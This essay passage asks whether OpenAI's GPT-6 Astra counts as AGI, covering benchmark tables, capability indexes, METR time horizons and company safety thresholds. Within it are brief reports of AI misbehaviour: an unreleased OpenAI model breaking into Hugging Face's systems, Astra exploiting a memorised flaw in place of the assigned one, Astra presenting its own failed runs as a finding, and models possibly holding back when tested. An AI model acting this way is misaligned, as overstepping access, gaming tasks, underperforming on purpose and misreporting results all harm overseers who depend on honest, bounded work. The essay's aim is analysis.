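"I'd be amazed if it really has matched all human cognitive capabilities," Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told the magazine. He promised to eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. People can test this, though Walsh didn't give an example. His standard is higher than some definitions of AGI, because a system could outperform people at most paid work and still fail at something that an eight-year-old finds easy. Walsh also pointed out that ARC-AGI-3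 measures on-the-spot reasoning and adaptation, which are only part of human intelligence, and doubted that there would ever be a single test for AGI.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, objected to the definitions themselves. She argued that "generally smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans, at which tasks or with which tools. She also thought the charter's phrase placed economic output above care, ethical judgement and social knowledge, with no explanation of why economic output should decide what counts as general intelligence. Johnson didn't believe Astra was AGI, because she thought no definition or measurement was stable enough to support that judgement.

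Johnson's argument works well against Brockman, who hadn't said what he meant, but it is less convincing as a general rule. Some definitions are specific enough to apply, and Astra fails at least one of them, since Metaculus's harder question requires a system that can assemble a model car. Without any definition, nobody could say that Astra is not AGI either. If Johnson's reasoning is right, Brockman's claim is untestable rather than false.

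Siegler thought that AGI had become a marketing term, that Brockman was using it as one, and that the announcement distracted from impressive work. He expected nothing to change overnight, and thought that a company that told people otherwise could worsen the public's growing hostility to AI.

### The share offering

OpenAI had a commercial reason to make Astra sound historic because it was preparing to go public. Information Age put the company's value at more than $852 billion, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We're in the 'AGI Era' With Release of GPT-6 Astra* mentioned a reported target of over $1 trillion. Walsh agreed with Altman that AGI was an irrelevant marketing term, but said it was "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which needed to "achieve" it to keep raising money.

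OpenAI's plans to sell shares make Brockman's statement weak evidence, because they gave him reason to say something similar whether or not it was true. The statement could still be true, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 don't depend on those plans. The organisation that measured the results refused to call the model AGI, so it did little to promote the offering.

The commercial motive also does not fully explain the timing. Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025 while discussing GPT-5, OpenAI's own new model, and money mattered to the company then too. This does not fit well with Gizmodo's suggestion that he dismissed the term when OpenAI needed to play down its competitors' progress, and that the company found it useful again once it had its own progress to advertise.

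By September 2026, OpenAI also had Astra, which could do much more than GPT-5, and talk of AGI no longer carried a contractual risk. In August 2025, Microsoft was reportedly pushing to remove the AGI clause from its agreement with OpenAI and had considered walking away from the deal, so a loose remark about AGI by an OpenAI executive could have complicated the negotiations.

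## Can benchmarks show how close a model is to general intelligence?

OpenAI introduced Astra as the most intelligent model in the world. OpenAI's launch table lists scores for both Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on 16 measures of ability, and Astra is ahead on 14. The other two weaken OpenAI's claim because they are among the broadest measures in the table.

| Measure | What it covers | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
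|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract visual puzzles | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| HealthBench Professional | Medical questions | 63.4% | 58.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Computer tasks done with typed commands | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Very hard questions from many academic subjects | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index 4.1.1 | A testing company's combined score from several benchmarks | 61.2 | 65.7 |

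Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI kept editing the table after the launch, but the edits don't resolve the puzzle. According to The Next Web, OpenAI changed Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score from 87.8% to 78%, and finally to 83%. OpenAI's page lists 87.8% for Fable 5.1 and 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so either OpenAI restored the original figure or The Next Web read the wrong column. Astra leads on FrontierMath in every version. None of the changes The Next Web describes affects the two measures on which Fable 5.1 leads, although OpenAI's Dutch version of the page omits Astra's score on Humanity's Last Exam with tools.

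Some of the edits show how much a score can depend on test conditions. Sol's score on a set of recent flaws in the Chrome browser went from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI explains in a footnote that the benchmark stops a model after 300 turns, and that Sol did about twice as well when it ran into fewer limits. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves is "benchmaxxing". Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI replied that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies should say what changed whenever they revise one. Following Chen's suggestion would take little effort, and it would have prevented most of the suspicion of OpenAI.

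Astra's lead in mathematics also rests on few questions. The percentages are consistent with a 41-problem test on which Astra solved 40 and Fable 5.1 solved 36. A four-problem gap could well be real, but it is weak evidence for a ranking.

The table also lacks some scores for Fable 5.1. OpenAI left it out of three biology and chemistry benchmarks because it refused most of the questions. On HealthBench, OpenAI let another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, answer whenever Fable 5.1 refused, so the 58.1% score partly reflects Opus 5's answers. The refusals show Anthropic's caution about these subjects and don't show that Fable 5.1 couldn't answer. OpenAI also gives no figure for Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's coding agent index, where The Next Web reports that it leads Astra by 70 to 67.

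One sensible definition is that a model is on the frontier if no other model matches or beats it on everything. Astra and Fable 5.1 both qualify, since each is better than the other at something. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also qualifies because it has the highest score on *DAYJOB*, a set of 50 professional tax assignments from Surge AI, a company that sells training data. Sonnet 5.5 passes 10.8% of its attempts, compared with 9.6% for Fable 5.1 and 4.8% for Astra. With enough different tests, nearly every recent model would be on the frontier, so choosing a single best model requires deciding how much each test counts.

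### How an index turns many tests into one number

A capability index makes that decision with a formula. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, is one of the best documented. Epoch AI built it because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so a model from 2023 and a model from 2026 may have no useful test in common.

The index gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty and a slope. It assumes that

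expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, the formula gives these scores:

| Capability | Expected score | Gain from ten more units of capability |
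|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50% | |
| 160 | 73% | 23 points |
| 170 | 88% | 15 points |
| 180 | 95% | 7 points |
| 190 | 98% | 3 points |

Each row adds the same amount of capability, but the score rises less each time because the test is running out of questions that are hard enough. Someone who watched only this benchmark would think progress had nearly stopped at 180.

Epoch doesn't know the capabilities or difficulties in advance, so it estimates them together, using models tested on more than one benchmark. For example, if a model scores 73% on the benchmark above, its capability is about 160. If the same model scores 27% on a newer benchmark with the same slope, that benchmark's difficulty must be about 170. A later model that scores 73% on the newer benchmark then has a capability of about 180, even if it was never tested on the older one. With enough overlaps, Epoch can compare models released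 years apart.

The scale's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to get convenient numbers. It says that a score means nothing by itself, so only differences between models' scores are informative. A ten-point gain is supposed to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, which has no maximum.

A saturated test is a poor guide to capability because one lucky answer can change the estimate a lot. If we use the formula to work back from a score to a model's capability, on a 41-problem test with a slope of 0.1, going from 20 correct answers to 21 raises the estimate by about one unit, while going from 39 to 40 raises it by about seven. A perfect score puts no upper limit on the estimate. Epoch requires a model to score between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in a field before it will calculate a separate index for that field, so Astra's 97.6% on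 FrontierMath Tier 4 would not count toward that minimum.

At launch, Astra ranked first on Epoch's index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reports scores of 166 for Astra, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol. At about the same time, Artificial Analysis had Fable 5.1 ahead by four and a half points on its own index. The two indexes combine different tests in different ways, so they can disagree without either organisation having made a mistake. Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index the next day with harder tasks and more private questions. The marketing-software company Improvado later reported a tie at 53, presumably on the rebuilt version, so Fable 5.1 may have lost its lead because the questions changed.

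A gap of two units is also small. On the example benchmark, it would mean scores of about 83% and 80%. Epoch AI estimates Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, at about 162, with a range that starts at 159, so the uncertainty about a single model can exceed the gap between two rivals. The estimates also change when new results come in. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October, Astra's value had changed to 169 and Fable 5.1's to 166.

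The result also depends on how many benchmarks cover each subject. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the method, explains that Epoch uses each benchmark's average score because results for individual questions often aren't available. So splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice as much, even though the questions were the same. An index built from ten overlapping mathematics tests and one memory test would mostly measure mathematics.

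### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures AI capability in human working time rather than abstract units. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, has the model attempt it, and fits a logistic curve to the results. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* collects these measurements, and METR updates it when it tests new models.

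The curve is like Epoch's, except that the length of the task takes the place of difficulty. Length enters as a logarithm, so that each doubling counts equally:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (log2 horizon − log2 task length)))

With a slope of 0.6, a model with a time horizon of four hours would succeed at 77% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 23% of sixteen-hour tasks. Most employers would want a success rate above 50%. The same model reaches 80% only on tasks of about 48 minutes or less, so requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortens the time horizon by a factor of five.

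METR (2026) explains that a four-hour horizon refers to the amount of human labour a model can replace with a 50% success rate, and that models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do. People often misread the figure as the length of time a model can work alone.

The main problem is measuring performance on the longest tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31, so most of the human times for long tasks are estimates. The new tasks lowered the upper end of the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times, but METR still called the range very wide. A month later, METR described even the larger collection as "nearly saturated".

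Saturation hurts a time horizon for much the same reason it hurts a benchmark score. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model sometimes fails. If the true horizon is sixteen hours, the model will pass about 92% of one-hour tasks, so adding more of them would hardly help locate the 50% point. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made this complaint about the result for Claude Opus 4.6. Someone apparently on METR's staff replied, agreeing that the group could not measure that model's horizon accurately with the tasks it had.

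With so little data on long tasks, the estimates depend more on statistical details. METR found a mistake in how its statistical model handled regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. Correcting it lowered the estimated horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on older ones.

Longer tasks would fix the measurement problem, but they wouldn't be any more like ordinary work. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR's tasks share a weakness with the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, because both are well defined and self-contained. A month-long horizon on programming tasks would be remarkable, but it would be weak evidence that the model could run a school.

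### Do abilities rise together?

An index of general capability makes sense only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Human intelligence tests rest on a similar pattern: people who do well on one kind of mental test usually do somewhat better than average on the rest. Epoch makes this comparison and describes its index as an attempt to capture a broad ability that is useful in many tasks.

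There is decent evidence of such a common factor in AI models. In OpenAI's launch table, Astra is ahead of Sol on all 33 ability measures that have scores for both, in subjects from spreadsheets to hacking. When Epoch launched its index, it also found that a five-unit gain went with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch and METR built their measures separately and with different methods, so this agreement would be surprising if benchmark scores had nothing in common.

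The 33 wins are weaker evidence than they look, because OpenAI chose which results to publish. The Next Web reports much less impressive results from Artificial Analysis. Astra scored 61 on its index, the same as Sol after rounding. Astra made far fewer false statements than Sol on a knowledge test but did worse on banking customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. OpenAI reported that Astra was better than Sol at long documents, but it used different tests.

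Scores can also rise together because developers increase training compute, improve their data and train models on many kinds of task at once. This would produce a strong correlation among the abilities they work on, even if those abilities were otherwise largely unrelated. The common factor may therefore be useful for predicting a model's score on another programming test, but not its performance on something that no developer has tried to train.

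For example, an index made of mathematics, programming and science tests would have shown that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4, but not that it still lacked long-term memory.

Models are uneven even in the fields that developers care about most. Lee also breaks Epoch's index down by subject. Astra scores 170 on mathematics, a record when Lee wrote, but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167. Their overall scores of 166 and 164 don't show that the two models are good at different things. Epoch's researchers have noticed a broader pattern in benchmark scores, which they half-jokingly call "Claudiness" after Anthropic's models, which tend to be relatively strong as agents and relatively weak at mathematics and vision.

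### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch has also tested whether models that do well on its index can do the work of its staff. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects. Mantell and Stewart write that each model got about as much background as a new employee, and its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

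Epoch graded the results against a rubric, a list of the requirements it would expect an employee to meet. The top-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of them on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to replacing an employee, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision, and the requirements the models met may have been the easy ones.

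In a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, without checking whether the result made sense. An ordinary benchmark might well have missed this mistake, because the code worked and the analysis looked reasonable. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a chart with too much information.

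*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a further round, which Epoch published on 17 November. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two were roughly level at the top of Epoch's index. Two Claude models reached the standard of a hired contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for using models to check one another.

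A gap of 17 points is large for two models with the same index value. On a test with the slope in the earlier example, a gap that size would normally correspond to a difference of about nine units on the index. Some of it could be chance, since a dozen or so hand-graded tasks is a small sample, and another organisation might value different qualities in a report. But equal index values clearly didn't guarantee equal performance at work. An employer would learn more from trying both models on a few of its own tasks than from studying their index values.

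Benchmarks are of some use for predicting real work. The models at the top of the index also did better than the others in Epoch's offices, and open-weight models, which generally trail on the index, struggled even with well-defined tasks in October. The index seems to show large differences between models fairly well but small ones poorly.

### From an index to AGI

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. GPT-5 scored 150. The difference may reflect substantial progress, but the model with the highest score is not necessarily the closest to AGI, even if the index measures general capability.

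Nobody has established what score on the index would correspond to AGI. It could be 180 or 250, or there might be no score that guarantees a model qualifies. The index can't show which is true because Epoch set its units using two AI models and no people. Epoch also uses "general" in a narrower sense, for whatever the included benchmarks have in common, while most definitions of AGI refer to the whole range of things people can do.

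The ranking of models can change with the choice of tasks. GDPx, a newer benchmark, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and financial trading. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (*GDPx*, 2026) say they left out industries such as government, real estate and insurance because they expect advanced models to earn most of their money elsewhere. The best model scored only 12% when the benchmark came out. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was in first place by late November, even though they thought it was bad at software engineering. It had finished 17 points behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch's own work. GDPx's choice of tasks is reasonable for an investor but strange for measuring AGI, since it leaves out much of what people do for a living.

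*AI Measurement Science*, from a laboratory at Stanford University, argues that people often design benchmarks with no formal account of what they measure, and that a model's average accuracy reveals little about where it fails or how its abilities will carry over to other tasks. To infer that the model with the best scores is the closest to AGI, one needs a reason other than the scores to think that the tests represent everything else.

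Defenders of benchmarks can reply that these are faults of the current tests, not of testing in general. Burnell and colleagues want to collect human results on the same tasks, which would give an index the reference point it lacks.

Some tests already have human baselines, and how well a model compares depends on which people are chosen. Epoch AI has models play Slay the Spire, a deck-building strategy game. GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of its games at the basic difficulty but only 17% at the hardest, far below the estimated 85% for top players. Epoch AI also reports that on a test based on the board game Earthborne Rangers, leading models have averaged better than the median human since Astra's release and occasionally match the best.

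A harder problem is that people and models find different things difficult, while the logistic formula assumes that each benchmark has the same difficulty for everyone. For example, people might score 90% on a memory test and 10% on a mathematics test, while a model's scores are reversed. With the usual slope of 0.1, fitting the people's scores requires the mathematics test to be 44 units harder than the memory test, but fitting the model's scores requires it to be 44 units easier. The best compromise gives people and the model the same capability and predicts a score of 50% for both on both tests. The index would therefore place the model at human level, even though all four predictions are off by 40 percentage points.

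Comparing a model with people separately in each area, as Burnell and colleagues' profiles do, avoids this problem but no longer gives a single number. It also shows the model's worst area, which a rising index can hide.

Epoch's workplace test already has a meaningful reference point, because a score of 100% means that the organisation would accept the work. It covers only one small employer, but other employers could copy the idea. To measure closeness to AGI, such a test would have to keep counting tasks that models have learned to do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing such tasks, the average score could stay near 65% for years while models take over more and more of the job.

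## Do the thresholds in company safety frameworks mark steps toward AGI?

The large AI companies' safety frameworks list abilities that would make a model dangerous, and the companies promise extra safeguards once a model has them. These thresholds serve a different purpose from marking where AGI begins, a point nobody has marked on a capability index. A hacking threshold, for example, marks danger in a single field. OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached its top level for hacking, and Greg Brockman declared the AGI era two days later, so the two announcements were easy to mistake for a single claim. The companies also have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. These come closer to a claim about general ability, though they mostly concern how fast AI is improving.

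### From a described ability to a safeguard

A capability threshold describes something a model might be able to do. The company picks tests that should reveal the ability, and people judge the results. If they conclude that the model has the ability, the company applies safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, "High" and "Critical", for each of biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at "High" makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and one at "Critical" opens a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

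In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices (people with only basic technical training) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means compared with what they could have done with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI can't test this directly without helping amateurs make weapons, so it mostly tests whether a model can solve the laboratory problems that would hold a novice back. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results of four such tests.

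| Test | OpenAI's line | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge that people usually gain by experience | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Most of these thresholds are close to the 80th percentile of scores among the experts tested. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because safety training might make a model refuse questions it could answer. On the third test, which has 60 questions, Astra answered 38 correctly and reached the threshold only after OpenAI added 16 refusals or partial answers. A model that refused every question would score 100%, so the adjusted score is only an upper limit.

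Astra passed three of the four lines, and OpenAI rated it High as a precaution. OpenAI thinks that two of the tests may be saturated and that studies with people in real laboratories could change its conclusion. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

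If a model is rated High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must have strong safeguards before releasing it. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, and it has promised to halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards should be.

### How the three frameworks differ

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it compared, and conditions for halting development in eight. The companies chose their thresholds separately, so the same model can cross one company's threshold but not another's. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes how the three leading companies' thresholds differed as of July 2026.

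| Company and framework | A threshold for misuse | A threshold for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) | Critical, cyber: the model can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" | Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
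| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.2, April 2026) | Biological and chemical, lower level: the model can help produce weapons of a known kind | "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", plausibly because of automation |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0, September 2025) | Cyber: the model provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm "at severe scale" | People have used the model to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

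"Uplift" is the extra help that attackers get from a model. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold therefore depends on how much harm follows, whereas OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues estimate harm with a simple product:

expected harm per year = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

A model could fall below a harm-based threshold without losing any ability. Suppose criminals attempt a certain attack 1,000 times a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $20 million. The expected harm is $200 million a year. A model that doubles the chance of success adds $200 million. If the company gives access only to vetted customers, and this prevents nine-tenths of the extra harm, the same model adds $20 million. Better defences would also lower the figure.

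Anthropic has no cyber threshold. An earlier version of its policy mentioned sophisticated cyberattacks but left the exact threshold for later, and Anthropic dropped the category in February 2026. Two months later it announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. Anthropic still tests for hacking ability, but its policy doesn't commit it to any particular safeguard in response. Counting the thresholds each company's models have crossed would therefore be a poor way to rank the companies, even by how dangerous their models are.

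The AI research thresholds are more alike than they look. Anthropic explains that doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times, and doubling the rate would raise that to about 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress.

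OpenAI's threshold requires a fivefold speed-up for "several months". If that means three months, the company would make 15 months' worth of progress and end up 12 months ahead of the old trend. A year at Anthropic's doubled rate also puts a company 12 months ahead. OpenAI's threshold requires the same head start in a quarter of the time, so it takes more advanced AI to reach it.

This makes OpenAI's threshold the more permissive one, as the online essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* complains. The essay also objects that OpenAI doesn't define a "generational" improvement and that the company certifies itself. When OpenAI assessed GPT-5.5, AI self-improvement was the only one of the three areas with no outside evaluators. The essay proposes a halt once a model's time horizon, as METR measures it, passes two months, with an independent body doing the evaluation.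 That rule would be much clearer, but METR would first need a new set of much longer tasks.

OpenAI also has a lower threshold for AI research, called High. A model reaches it if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would have helped in 2024. This is the only threshold in the framework that OpenAI defines by comparison with an ordinary professional, so it most resembles a definition of AGI, though it covers only one occupation.

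### Astra's "Critical" rating

OpenAI classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find many previously unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, which was still in development. By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). No earlier OpenAI model had gone beyond High.

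Benchmarks played a part in the decision, but the most impressive score was not very reliable. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's software into attacks. On one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the benchmark from flaws published after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and it used two unreported flaws.

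The stronger evidence came from long laboratory experiments on real software. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary tools, then supervised it without offering any ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a widely used browser. The experts then realised their copy lacked some of the protections in the official release, and Astra spent another 12 hours adapting its attack to that release. In a separate experiment, it took no more than 12 hours to find a way to gain extra privileges on a hardened operating system.

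It is debatable whether these results meet the threshold as worded, because one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still had good reason to choose the higher rating, since waiting for a clearer result would have meant developing a possibly Critical model with weaker safeguards.

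The rating did slow Astra down, although its effect is hard to separate from that of a security breach. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It kept a larger training run on hold until 28 August, when it judged that its new security requirements were in place. OpenAI both wrote those requirements and judged whether it had met them, as its framework allows.

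OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring models during training and testing used roughly 20% as much computing as running the models. In the same post, OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training more thoroughly.

Customers got a restricted version of Astra. It will review code for flaws and help fix them, but it usually refuses to write a sample attack that proves a flaw is dangerous. In OpenAI's tests, this version completed 2.4% of requests for such attacks, while Astra completed 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme that relaxes some of the safeguards for people who defend computer systems. The Critical rating therefore describes capabilities of the underlying model that most Astra users never see.

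OpenAI rated Astra much lower for AI self-improvement, where it didn't reach even the High threshold. Astra solved 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix, but that score was below OpenAI's threshold. Brockman thought people might look back on Astra as the first AGI, but his company judged that it was not yet as useful to OpenAI's researchers as a good mid-career engineer would have been in 2024.

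### How fast did Mythos improve?

Anterola and colleagues wanted a threshold for AI research that outsiders could check without relying on the company's judgement. They propose that a company has crossed it if its models improve at least five times faster than the trend over at least three months. They took the factor of five from OpenAI's threshold because it was the least demanding threshold that the three companies had, in effect, already accepted.

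They tried it on Claude Mythos Preview, using scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic chose different benchmarks from Epoch, so these scores don't match Epoch's public ones. The calculation is

points per year = points gained ÷ days between releases × 365

| Comparison | Scores | Days | Points per year | Multiple of earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 122 to 138 | 357 | 16.4 | 1 |
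| Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos | 152 to 161 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos | 145 to 161 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.7 |

The two results for Mythos use the same earlier pace and differ only in which model Mythos is compared with. Its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.6, came only 61 days before it, and the rule requires at least three months. Anterola and colleagues therefore used the model before that, Opus 4.5, for their main result, which is the lower figure of 2.7. Anthropic gained 16 points in both periods, first in 357 days and then in 134, and 357 divided by 134 is about 2.7.

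The longer comparison is also less sensitive to small errors. Anterola and colleagues took the scores from a PDF and warn that they are slightly imprecise. An error of one point would change the 3.3 by almost 0.4, but the 2.7 by less than 0.2. Neither figure is close to five. Mythos would have needed to score about 175, instead of 161, to reach the line from Opus 4.5.

Anthropic's own threshold is a doubling, however, and although both figures are above two, they don't show that Mythos crossed it. Two years' progress in one year would put Anthropic twelve months ahead of the old trend, but the second period put it only 357 − 134 = 223 days ahead, or a little over seven months. If Anthropic had kept up that pace for a full year, it would have comfortably passed twelve months. The threshold also covers a doubling that Anthropic "expects" but hasn't yet observed, so outsiders can't tell from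 scores alone whether Mythos crossed it.

The cause of the speed-up also matters, because Anthropic's threshold requires that automation could plausibly account for much of it, and a sudden increase in computing power or staff could produce the same scores. Mythos can't have caused the improvement, because Anthropic made the improvement before Mythos was available to help. At most, the figures show how much earlier models helped. A company could also make its progress look slower by delaying a release, so Anterola and colleagues would prefer to count from the day a model becomes available inside the company.

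A test like this measures how fast AI is improving, not how capable it has become. A company with a mediocre model could cross the fivefold threshold by improving it very quickly. Another company could reach AGI at a steady pace without crossing the threshold, though it might well cross it soon afterwards, once its AGI started doing research.

### Danger without generality

None of the frameworks lowers a model's rating because of what the model can't do. A model rated Critical in cybersecurity keeps that rating even if it can't write a clear letter. In principle, then, a model could cross every threshold and still not be AGI.

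Abacus, the imaginary system described earlier, is superhuman at mathematics and programming but remembers almost nothing between sessions. It could probably still reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, since Astra's attacks took only a day or two. AI research relies heavily on mathematics and programming, so thousands of copies of Abacus might speed it up a great deal. If its makers added a specialised tool for designing viruses, Abacus might also cross the highest biological threshold. Even then, it would fail most definitions of AGI because of its poor memory.

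This example is weakest on AI research. A superhuman research scientist has to choose worthwhile questions and notice when a result makes no sense, and Astra failed to notice this in Epoch's workplace test. A system that could do both would have a fairly wide range of abilities. But OpenAI's threshold doesn't require those abilities, because a fivefold speed-up counts however it comes about. AI experiments run on computers and often give quick, measurable results, so a system might make up for poor judgement by trying an enormous number of ideas.

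Real models also show that dangerous abilities don't all rise with general ones. In Anthropic's trials, experts using Opus 4.5 did 1.97 times as well at planning a biological threat as those without it, just short of the twofold improvement Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Opus 4.6 scored seven points higher on Anthropic's index, yet Anthropic judged it slightly less helpful and found it made more serious mistakes. The trials were small, so this could be chance, and a model that recognises a test may hold back. Similarly, Astra was far better than Sol at hacking but no better at predicting which altered virus shells would assemble properly, scoring 0.528 to Sol's 0.529.

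An earlier version of OpenAI's framework tracked something closer to general ability. It called this "model autonomy", which covered long independent work, self-replication and self-improvement. Of these, OpenAI kept thresholds only for self-improvement in 2025. It moved long independent work to a list of subjects for further research, because it didn't yet understand the danger well enough to set a threshold. That is reasonable for a safety policy, but it means the thresholds leave out an ability that matters a lot to most definitions of AGI.

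### What a general model would be expected to cross

An AGI that stays below all the thresholds is much harder to imagine. If a system can do any mental work that a competent professional can, it can help a novice in the laboratory as a virologist would, and do the work of a mid-career research engineer. It should therefore reach OpenAI's High level in biology and AI self-improvement, and most likely in cybersecurity too.

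The Critical level, by contrast, includes abilities beyond those of a typical professional. Very few security professionals could break into a hardened browser alone in two days, and the research threshold describes a superhuman scientist. A system that matched the typical professional in every field would count as AGI by some definitions but might still be only High in all three areas. However, its maker could run many copies at once, and enough copies working around the clock might produce a fivefold speed-up that no single copy could.

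Failing to reach High is therefore more informative than reaching it. Astra's rating below High for AI self-improvement in September is decent evidence that it wasn't AGI by the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation. The rating is weaker evidence that Astra wasn't AGI by the definition in OpenAI's charter, because research engineers do only a tiny part of the world's paid work.

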